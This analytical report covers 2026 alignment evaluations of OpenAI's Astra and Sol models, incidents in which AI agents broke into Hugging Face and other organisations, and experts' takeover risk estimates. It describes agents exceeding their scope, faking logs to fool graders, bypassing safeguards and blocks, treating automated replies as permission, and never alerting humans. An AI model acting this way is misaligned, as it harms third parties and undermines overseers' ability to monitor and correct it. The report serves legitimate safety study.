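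In the second test, the obstacle was a workplace restriction, such as a content policy or a file the agent was not allowed to open. The stakes were mostly low, but Astra still tried to get round the restriction in about one run in five.

OpenAI built both tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra couldn't have been trained on them. That makes them better evidence than tests a developer also uses to guide training, though Astra's training may well have included similar situations.

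The hacking test uses a honeypot, a target that researchers plant to see whether anyone attacks it. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking exercises, and put a second copy of the prize in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. OpenAI's agents had been working on problems like these when they broke into Hugging Face. Astra never attacked the planted copy, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. Sol attacked the planted copy in 48% of runs, according to the figure OpenAI gave at launch, and in 59.6% on a slightly updated version of the test. Astra's rate was zero on both versions.

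OpenAI says it did not build training tasks to imitate the honeypot, although it penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. If so, Astra's training generalised to a new setting, as alignment training is supposed to. Still, the setting closely resembled a well-known failure that OpenAI had good reason to prevent.

OpenAI also designed the message board test in response to the Hugging Face attack, in which agents had coordinated with one another. Each model had a browsing task and no internet connection, but could read a saved copy of a message board where other agents seemed to be asking for private information or favours. OpenAI revised the test repeatedly to make misbehaviour more likely. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs, compared with 84% for Sol, but never did what the messages asked.

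Astra was also more honest. In coding tasks that OpenAI chose because they tempt models to lie, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When OpenAI took away the search tool that a task needed, Sol was ten times as likely not to mention this in its final answer. OpenAI later reported rates of 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra on the missing-tool test, a ratio of nearly fifty to one. Astra is clearly better at this, but the size of the gap depends a lot on the version of the test.

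### The computer-use test

Another of OpenAI's tests covers office work in email, web browsers, sales software and similar applications. Every task can be done safely, but ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions make it easy for a model to send data to the wrong person or buy something without approval.

At launch, OpenAI reported that the failure rate had fallen from 22.0% for Sol to 2.4% for Astra, but the system card gives 18.8% and 3.4%. The figures probably differ because OpenAI used a simpler research set-up for the launch results so that it could also test Anthropic's models. It says that its production set-up can produce different error rates.

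| Set-up | Sol | Astra | Sol's rate ÷ Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch figures, no added protection | 22.0% | 2.4% | 9.2 |
| Launch figures, with Auto-review | 4.3% | 1.8% | 2.4 |
| System card, no added protection | 18.8% | 3.4% | 5.5 |
| System card, with confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.7 |

The confirmation policy is a set of instructions about when the model must stop and get the user's approval. With either protection in place, Astra still does better than Sol, but by a factor of two or three instead of five to nine, because the protections prevent most of Sol's failures. Customers normally get these protections, so the smaller ratios are closer to the improvement they would notice, but the larger ratios are more relevant to whether the model itself is better aligned.

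OpenAI also calls Astra the world's most aligned model. At launch, the only alignment scores it published for Anthropic's models came from this test, where Claude Fable 5.1 failed 9.5% of the time and Claude Opus 5 failed 11.5%. OpenAI wrote the test and trained Astra to be careful in this kind of work, and the two companies' safeguards differ. The result suggests that Astra is good at office work, but it isn't enough to rank the models on overall alignment.

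Gray Swan, an outside firm that tests AI systems by attacking them, confirmed a related improvement. It used 1,810 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or file to hijack an agent that reads it. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

### Replaying ordinary coding work

Researchers design most of these tests to provoke failure, so the results are a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. The replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks is a better guide. Sol and Astra each redid the last part of every task while another AI model simulated the tools' responses. The simulating model could run code in a reconstructed copy of the original workspace.

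To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI showed Sol pairs of transcripts, one original and one simulated, and asked which was real. Sol chose Astra's simulated transcript 42.6% of the time. Random guessing would give about 50%, so the simulation is fairly convincing but not perfect.

Serious flags fell 53%, from 73 for Sol to 34 for Astra, but these counts are small, so some of the drop could be due to chance. If the flags are independent, the usual 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. Less serious flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. Astra did worse than Sol in one category, looking for passwords and other credentials more often.

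The count also depends on how much Astra wrote down, because OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought. However, the published examples suggest that the monitor did not rely only on explicit admissions. In one, Astra edited a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to go live, adding an exception. In another, a system blocked Astra from adding test users, and it wrote them directly into the database. Anyone reading the log of Astra's actions could have caught either case.

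That makes it unlikely that Astra's serious misbehaviour has simply become invisible. But the examples all come from cases the monitor caught, so we can't use them to judge the ones it missed. OpenAI did not publish a count based on actions alone, which would miss some deception but would show whether the improvement remains when the monitor ignores everything Astra wrote to itself.

The honeypot and Auto-review tests do not have this weakness, because failures are visible in the model's actions. Astra may recognise staged tests like these, but it also improved on the replayed tasks. Its improvement on both kinds of test, which have different flaws, is the best evidence that it is better aligned.

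### Why AISI found more unauthorised attacks

AISI tested whether AI agents would stick to a cybersecurity exercise or launch a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. It based the test on real cases in which agents had attacked open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The exercises were hard, earlier attempts at them had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated every tool and outside system, so the agents could not harm anyone.

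Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). During these attacks, Astra deceived the simulated developers of the software it was attacking. AISI says that in simulations Astra conducts this kind of unsanctioned activity more often than previous OpenAI models.

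The system card has a lower figure for Astra, 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. OpenAI published that figure on 3 September, while AISI was still running follow-up experiments, and AISI reported the 29.2% on 28 September. The two figures probably describe different sets of runs, so the difference shouldn't be read as a rise in Astra's misbehaviour over the month. The 29.2% is the figure comparable with Sol's 6.3%.

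AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity, which is a good reason not to expect Astra's customers to see such attacks in a third of their hacking exercises. But that doesn't explain why Astra did so well on the honeypot and so badly here, because OpenAI ran the honeypot without its cyber safeguards too.

Greater capability explains more of the difference between Sol and Astra. AISI's headline figures count completed attacks, and a model has to be both willing and able to complete one. Suppose the two models were equally willing and each attempted an attack in 30% of runs. If Sol completed about one attempt in five and Astra completed nearly all of them, the results would look much like AISI's. The models do differ greatly in ability. AISI later tested both on a well-defended simulated company network with no human defenders, and Help Net Security's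 *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none.

Greater ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate, not only that it finished more of them. The explanation is also not very comforting, because the harm to victims depends on how many attacks succeed, which depends on both willingness and ability.

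The wording of the instructions had the largest measured effect. When AISI told Astra more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds, attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs (12%) to 2 in 500 (0.4%). Astra seems to obey clear prohibitions nearly always, but to treat anything not clearly prohibited as allowed much more often than it should.

Something similar had happened on a live network in July 2026, when AISI ran 122 exercises with real internet access and later found unauthorised actions in ten of them. Sol took two of the actions, both in a single run out of 35. OpenAI notes that AISI had authorised attacks only on the simulated networks, but had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet. AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause. People will often give agents incomplete instructions, so models need to act safely even without a perfect brief.

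Astra asked for permission in 81% of runs, an improvement on its predecessors Sol and GPT-5.5, which never asked. But asking protects people only if the model waits for a real answer. AISI's system sent an automated reply telling Astra to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The remaining explanation is that Astra knew the targets were fake. It often considered this possibility in its reasoning, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. A model that attacks only fake targets is much less worrying than one that attacks real ones, but a model can mistake real targets for fake ones. OpenAI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models incorrectly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope.

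Apollo Research, the other outside tester, got results that favour Astra. It gave the models a simulated research task about AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000, or 0.17%. Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 further runs where the prompt explained that inaccurate data would harm welfare. In some of the 17 runs where it did falsify labels, however, it also repeated the false claims to a person or withheld a correction.

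### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that notices a test might behave better than usual because it expects someone to check. It might also behave worse, as AISI's experiment suggests, because it thinks nothing real is at stake. So evaluation awareness makes a score less informative, but doesn't always inflate it.

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to misbehave covertly. Covert misbehaviour fell sharply, but the models also remarked more often that someone was testing them. The researchers found that recognising a test made the models behave better, so they couldn't rule out that this caused part of the improvement.

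Models' awareness of being evaluated is now a larger problem. Apollo found that Astra expressed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its maximum setting. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. These rates are one reason Apollo drew no firm conclusion about Astra's alignment.

Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness less often on the replayed coding tasks, but the rate was still 9.6%, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI removed the tasks where either model's reasoning showed this awareness and recounted the serious flags. Astra still had about 57% fewer than Sol, compared with 53% fewer on the full set. So the evaluation awareness visible in Astra's reasoning can't explain the improvement.

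They can't rule out suspicions that Astra didn't write down, and Astra can do much more than Sol without writing anything down. OpenAI's check on realism has a similar limitation, because Sol did the judging and Astra may be better than Sol at telling a simulation from real work.

OpenAI also measures a broader habit it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the work instead of only about the task. It uses another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to look for metagaming in the chain of thought (CoT). Metagaming isn't always harmful, since a student who wonders what the examiner wants may still write an honest essay. OpenAI calls it oversight gaming when the model acts on such reasoning in a way that defeats the purpose of the test.

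Astra showed more of both than Sol in some tests and less in others. Metagaming was significantly more common in the honeypot test than in the replayed coding tasks. Astra's metagaming was mostly about whether the hacking problem was impossible on purpose, while Sol's also covered how the honeypot worked. OpenAI saw metagaming increase slightly during Astra's training, though the amount varied with the training data.

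These measurements matter because OpenAI says researchers can treat a test with a lot of metagaming like a contaminated one, meaning one the model saw in training. That is a significant concession, because OpenAI put the honeypot result near the top of its launch announcement. It is also hard to know how far to trust a low rate of oversight gaming, because the grader can only find reasoning that Astra writes down.

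OpenAI's account of the evidence became more cautious within a week. On 3 September, OpenAI wrote that Astra was better aligned than Sol and gave the test results without mentioning evaluation awareness at that point. On 9 September, it revised the system card to explain which tests it had built after training and how the honeypot related to the Hugging Face attack. It added that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

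The company revised the section on metagaming the same day. It now stresses that the section measures only what a model puts into words, and it replaced the phrase "undermining evaluation validity" with "oversight gaming". It also removed a chart comparing models, to reduce confusion, and added examples of flagged reasoning. The changes did not alter the main scores, but they make it harder to read the scores as proof of good values.

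### Whether a perfect score is a bad sign

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews AI releases, thinks some of Astra's best scores should worry people. He accepts that Astra is much better than Sol for everyday purposes, but it bothers him that its misbehaviour fell suddenly to zero in exactly the situations where someone would certainly catch it. Until now, misaligned models have usually misbehaved in plain sight, which let developers find problems early. A model clever enough to wait until nobody was watching would also score zero on the honeypot.

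Isaac King objected that critics like Mowshowitz would have called any score bad news. If they take a high rate of attacks as proof that a model is dangerous and a low rate as proof that it is hiding something, no result could count in its favour. Mowshowitz replied that he would have welcomed a smaller reduction, up to perhaps 50% to 75%, especially if it matched the other evidence, but that he finds the near-total absence of failures suspicious.

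I think both of them are partly right, and a made-up example shows how.

Suppose that, before the test, someone gives Astra a 30% chance of being well aligned, a 60% chance of being careless about limits, and a 10% chance of being misaligned but good at spotting tests. Suppose also that a well-aligned model would score zero on the honeypot 90% of the time, a careless one 5% of the time, and a misaligned one that is good at spotting tests 80% of the time.

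| Kind of model | Before the test | After a score of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Well aligned | 30% | 71% |
| Careless about limits | 60% | 8% |
| Misaligned but good at spotting tests | 10% | 21% |

The score nearly rules out a careless model, which more than doubles the chance that the model is well aligned but also doubles the chance that it is deceptive. The odds of a well-aligned model against a deceptive one rise only from 3 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1, so telling those two apart requires a different kind of evidence.

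Some of that evidence favours OpenAI. On 22 September, it published results for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model from the same generation as Astra. GPT-6 Sol has far less control over its chain of thought, following instructions about it 23.2% of the time compared with Astra's 60.9%, and it is worse at evading monitors that read only the chain of thought. Yet it also left the honeypot alone every time, and it had 36% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol in a replay of 50,319 coding tasks. A model that is worse at hiding shouldn't have done so well if better hiding were the main reason for the good scores.

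Astra's remaining failures also count against the idea that it is carefully faking good behaviour. It tried to get round workplace warnings in 19% of runs, and it attacked outside targets in AISI's test while writing about whether they were in scope. A consistently strategic model would have avoided both. Astra might still behave strategically only when the stakes seem high, but more of the results fit OpenAI's simpler explanation that it is overeager and still too willing to act when permissions are unclear.

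### What a good score is good for

A test score estimates how often a model fails in situations like those in the test. Astra's score of zero on the honeypot is good evidence that this version of the model rarely attacks planted targets during very hard hacking exercises. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of hacking exercise, as AISI's results show, and weaker still about work that looks nothing like hacking.

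The length of the job also matters. In late September, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that use Astra to handle recurring work. OpenAI tested whether a dot could do a series of tasks in the same workspace while keeping to the limits of each one, often without the user spelling out that the limits had changed. It flagged moderate violations in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. It found no severe violations.

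Dots did better when the limits were clear. In another test, OpenAI changed a dot's permissions or the scope of its work partway through. The dot passed 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission. In the four it failed, it was somewhat unclear what the dot was supposed to leave alone. This is the same weakness AISI found, but in a much more ordinary setting.

A good score may not carry over to the next version of a model either. OpenAI had presented respect for scope as one of GPT-6 Astra's main strengths. Only weeks later, Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* connects the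 decision to a concern that current safeguards might not be enough for future models.

The decision is also evidence that alignment tests can stop a release, which supports those who trust developers to act on bad results. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, about two weeks before TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported on it in early December. But if a developer keeps changing a model until it passes, the tests become part of the model's development, and passing them is weaker evidence that the model is aligned. Developers can limit this problem by writing new tests after training, as OpenAI did with two of Astra's, or by leaving the final tests to outsiders.

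New tests still tend to recreate known failures. OpenAI based its honeypot on the Hugging Face attack, and AISI based its simulation on attacks that agents had carried out. AISI considers this approach valuable but says a full assessment also requires finding failures that no earlier model has shown, which it calls an urgent and open technical question.

A takeover attempt would be a failure of that kind, and probably too rare to show up in ordinary tasks. Researchers could try to stage an opportunity for one, but a model capable of taking over might well recognise that it was staged, and researchers could not safely give it a real opportunity.

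## Incidents involving AI agents in 2026

Staged tests leave some doubt about how agents behave against real targets. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, leaving more than a thousand detailed records of their actions and reasoning. OpenAI described the incident in a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI agents, also investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices.

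### How a hacking test became an attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises that OpenAI later adapted for its honeypot test. Each agent got a program with a particular flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof that its attack had worked. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the safeguards it uses in its customer products. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

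Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked in the intended way, and OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas in an internal system that other agents could read. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work and agreed on signals for when to wait or go ahead, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments.

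On 10 July, an agent found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. The next day, agents combined these with previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one, and copied passwords, some private data and four private code repositories. The intrusion involved about 700 agents and went from a single server to administrator-level control in several parts of the network in less than 13 hours.

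### What the agents were after

In its technical timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 of the agents' actions, Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the agents' reasoning, came to a somewhat different view. Many of the agents already had the right flag, but they believed that a grader would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the flag by the wrong method. They hoped to find out how the grader worked and then fool it.

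In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, about 60 were mainly trying to learn about the grader or gain access to it, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' attempts. These figures are rough because an AI model classified the motives and the two categories overlap.

The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found the flag, so they could have submitted it days earlier and received full marks without breaking into a company.

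They also knew that the attack was outside their task. Agents often wrote this down, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." No agent tried to alert a human. The investigators' search found between three and six that considered doing so, but they decided that it wasn't their job or that they had no way to do it.

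Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the others. They volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs, or set up scripts that would report on the grader after the agents themselves had shut down. An agent that cares only about its own score has no reason to do this. Within days, these agents were working for the group's success as well as their own. However, OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate, several volunteers thought they had already ruined their own chances, and the group's goal was still to pass a test.

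### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, when an AI system that sorts its security alerts flagged it. The company locked the agents out on 13 July, about two days after they got in. It still didn't know whose model was responsible when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It had used AI to analyse the attack in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it ran an open model on its own computers.

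That is a success for defensive AI, but it didn't end most of the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed these runs, but they don't know what it was. By the time Hugging Face shut the agents out, the attack was much smaller.

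OpenAI had earlier chances to stop them:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July alert |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
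| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | They took it offline, blocked the known weaknesses and let tests resume on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
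| 20 July | Passwords in the agents' files matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

OpenAI therefore took nine days to connect the break-in to its own agents. By then, almost eight weeks had passed since its staff first saw an agent get onto the internet. The alert on 19 July was about one of OpenAI's own research clusters, not Hugging Face. Agents running on another unreleased model had taken administrator control of the cluster, using material that the earlier agents left behind. This model came from the same family as Astra but had different later training.

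Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The failures to act are harder to excuse. On 27 June, an alarm went off and responders identified the right test, but the test continued.

CoT monitors were not running on these tests. OpenAI says its current CoT monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about their plans. However, OpenAI is saying this in hindsight, and an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had stopped the run.

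### Which limits held

The agents did much less damage than they could have. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models or datasets, and it checked that the software it distributes was clean. The agents proposed a change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, but the change never reached a live product. OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected.

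The agents also kept to some limits of their own. One was able to email a researcher and proposed to the group that it ask for access to a private dataset. Another vetoed this as manipulation, and the first dropped the idea. An agent that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines chose not to, though it went on using its stolen access. A few agents refused to take part. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

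These limits are encouraging evidence about the model's training, but they depended only on the agents' own restraint. A less restrained agent with the same access could have emailed the researcher and wiped the machines.

The agents developed ways to falsify the logs of their work, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contain faked entries. All the fakes that they found were small, obvious tests aimed at the grader rather than at people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the faked entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators.

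### What the written reasoning added

Without the chains of thought, investigators could only have guessed why the agents broke into Hugging Face. The reasoning showed that most of them wanted to fool a grader, that they knew they were acting outside their permitted limits, and that they rarely thought about hiding from people. OpenAI also used the reasoning to look for the origins of the behaviour. In an earlier training run that contributed to the research model, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems they should not have accessed, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it.

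The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but, luckily for the investigators, hardly tried to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the grader wouldn't look at it. A model with Astra's ability to control its chain of thought, or to work without one, might have left much less evidence.

Even candid reasoning was hard to use because there was so much of it. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing credits. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

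In *Suspicious Minds*, written for the legal publication Lawfare in November, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. Hindustan Times compared two break-ins that show why this matters. When Anthropic's Mythos model hacked a real company during a test, it wrote that it was fairly confident the internet it was using was simulated. OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face, knew that their target was real. The two break-ins might look alike in a log of actions, but the first suggests that the developer should fix its tests, and the second that something is wrong with the model. Without the models' written reasoning, outsiders would have had little way to tell the difference.

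Holding the companies to account depends less on agents' written reasoning. No chain of thought is needed to establish that OpenAI's staff let a test continue on 27 June, and a law could make developers pay for damage regardless of why their agents caused it. In *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, The Record expected the incident to raise questions about liability and about when companies must disclose such attacks. Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to law enforcement, though its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. A decline in monitorability would therefore probably make it much harder to learn why an agent caused damage, but only somewhat harder to decide who should pay for it.

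### The pauses and what changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July, it reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but it found and stopped another version on 29 July. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI later explained in *Path to Astra* that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

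OpenAI describes several changes:

- It built more isolated environments for running agents and tightened their access to the internet.
- It now requires CoT monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. For models in Astra's class, the rule covers all use with tools.
- Automatic alerts now go to researchers and security engineers. For the most severe ones, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
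- It is training models to stop safely when a task is broken, and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

Some of this was still in progress when work restarted. On 26 August, OpenAI said that some research was slowly resuming under the new controls and that other work still needed upgrades.

The 30-minute rule is probably the most useful change, because it deals directly with what went wrong on 27 June. The monitoring requirement would have helped in July too, but it depends on models revealing their plans in writing. OpenAI released Astra eight days after announcing the requirement, and Astra reveals its plans in writing less than any of its predecessors.

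The new isolation soon failed too. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got round the limits on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped that run and announced that it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. This was far less serious than a break-in, but it shows that OpenAI could not yet reliably confine its agents.

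### Other incidents

Developers other than OpenAI also lost control of their agents in 2026. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). An outside contractor had told the models that they were in a simulation but had left them connected to the internet. O'Keefe and Winter report that Anthropic's agents also sent a false tip to a real police department, and that Google's Gemini escaped from another firm's test environment and hacked several companies. They also report that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May, and that independent researchers discovered the attack.

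| Whose agents | Known harm | Who reported it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | Private data, passwords and code taken | Hugging Face, five days after the break-in began; OpenAI came forward five days later |
| OpenAI (RubyGems) | An attack on a software service | Independent researchers, months later |
| Anthropic | Break-ins at three organisations; a malicious software package ran on 15 systems | Anthropic, three to four months after the earliest case |
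| Various developers, in tests by AISI | 19 unauthorised actions, in ten of 122 runs | AISI, after the runs |

In all but the first of these cases, people found out only after the agents had finished. None of the known harm came close to a catastrophe, but the delays matter because people can stop a dangerous plan only if they notice it in time.

### Two readings of the Hugging Face attack

Christiano thinks the attack unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would. The agents started with an ordinary task, gained access nobody had given them, recruited hundreds of other agents, broke into an outside company and ended up in control of the computers running their own test. In his view, the attack differed from a takeover attempt mainly because the agents didn't see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

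The attack also gives reason to doubt that AI can be controlled by having agents report each other. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in, and none told a human. Nearly all were copies of the same model, so it would be unwise to rely on them to police one another.

On the opposing reading, the harm was limited, and OpenAI found the causes and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that needed an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages that drew them away from their work. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came close to admitting that the summer's hacks were avoidable errors, and he wants developers to spend more on careful operations.

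An experiment by OpenAI gives this reading some support. The company repeated the hacking tasks with the instructions and software set-up it uses in its products, and found that models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. That looks more like the behaviour of an agent that badly needs clear limits than of one with a lasting plan of its own. Astra's later refusal to attack the honeypot also supports this reading.

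The attack was more of an "outlier" in size than in behaviour. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages and getting onto the internet since May, and other developers' agents broke into real companies without using a message board of 1,200 participants. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot", which is hard to reconcile with treating it as a freak accident.

Both readings of the July attack could be right. Its causes were mundane, but they still produced a large, coordinated attack that OpenAI didn't notice for more than a week. The readings differ on whether more capable agents would develop the ambition these agents lacked. Nobody has tested that on the research model. The independent investigation did not cover whether the model's agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and OpenAI has since locked the model away.

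### What incident counts leave out

A list of incidents includes only those that someone discovered and made public. The RubyGems attack did not become public for months. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and that METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. Until they do, a company may have many reported incidents because it is better at looking for them or more honest about them.

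It is also hard to turn incidents into a rate. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the July tests but has not published the exact number. If there were 20,000, about 3.5% of them attacked Hugging Face. Among those that had spent a few hours on the message board, over 90% did. Neither percentage measures how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, which is hard to estimate because developers rarely disclose how much their agents do in total. It is unclear whether to count July as one incident or as 700, one for each agent that attacked.

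Companies also influence what outsiders can learn. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the independent investigators to look only at the week of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the earlier behaviour in training and the later attack on OpenAI. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the investigators' report, although Wijk and colleagues say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their findings.

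Most of the known cases come from hacking tests, in which developers had switched off safeguards, set impossible tasks or accidentally left an internet connection open. Like staged tests, they are a poor guide to ordinary use. Misbehaviour is also unusually easy to recognise in hacking tests, because the victim of a break-in may complain. An agent that quietly did bad safety research would leave no such victim, so the incident might never be counted.

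## Expert estimates of the risk

Nobody can calculate the chance of a civilisational catastrophe from past incidents, because none has come close to one. The percentages people quote are personal judgements. They also refer to different events, with different deadlines and conditions, so two people can give different numbers without disagreeing.

### What individual researchers have said

In his November 2026 lectures, Christiano put the odds of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers take the quickest and easiest route to more powerful AI. He expects them to be more careful and hopes the real figure is much lower, but thinks the risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. He also says no quantitative model or set of comparable past events supports any particular number. Two months earlier, he had spoken of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible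 loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction, a narrower event than a takeover, at more than 10% within the next decade, so by about 2036. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives the date as 2030 instead, perhaps through confusion with a remark by Jacob Coxon. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Coxon as saying that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

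Several other researchers gave numerical estimates of the risk in the autumn of 2026. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (wennerberg, 2026) quotes a November post by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of AISI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje* reports an estimate from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called it absurdly high.

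| Who | Event | Deadline | Estimate | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | None for this figure | About 50% | Developers build AI as fast and easily as they can |
| Hubinger | Human extinction | Ten years | More than 10% | None |
| Shlegeris | Misalignment ends normal life through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war | One year | Maybe 20% | None |
| Irving | Human extinction | None | About 50% | None |
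| Williams (reported second-hand) | Human extinction | Three years | 70% | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Nanda | Human extinction | None | At least 10% | None |

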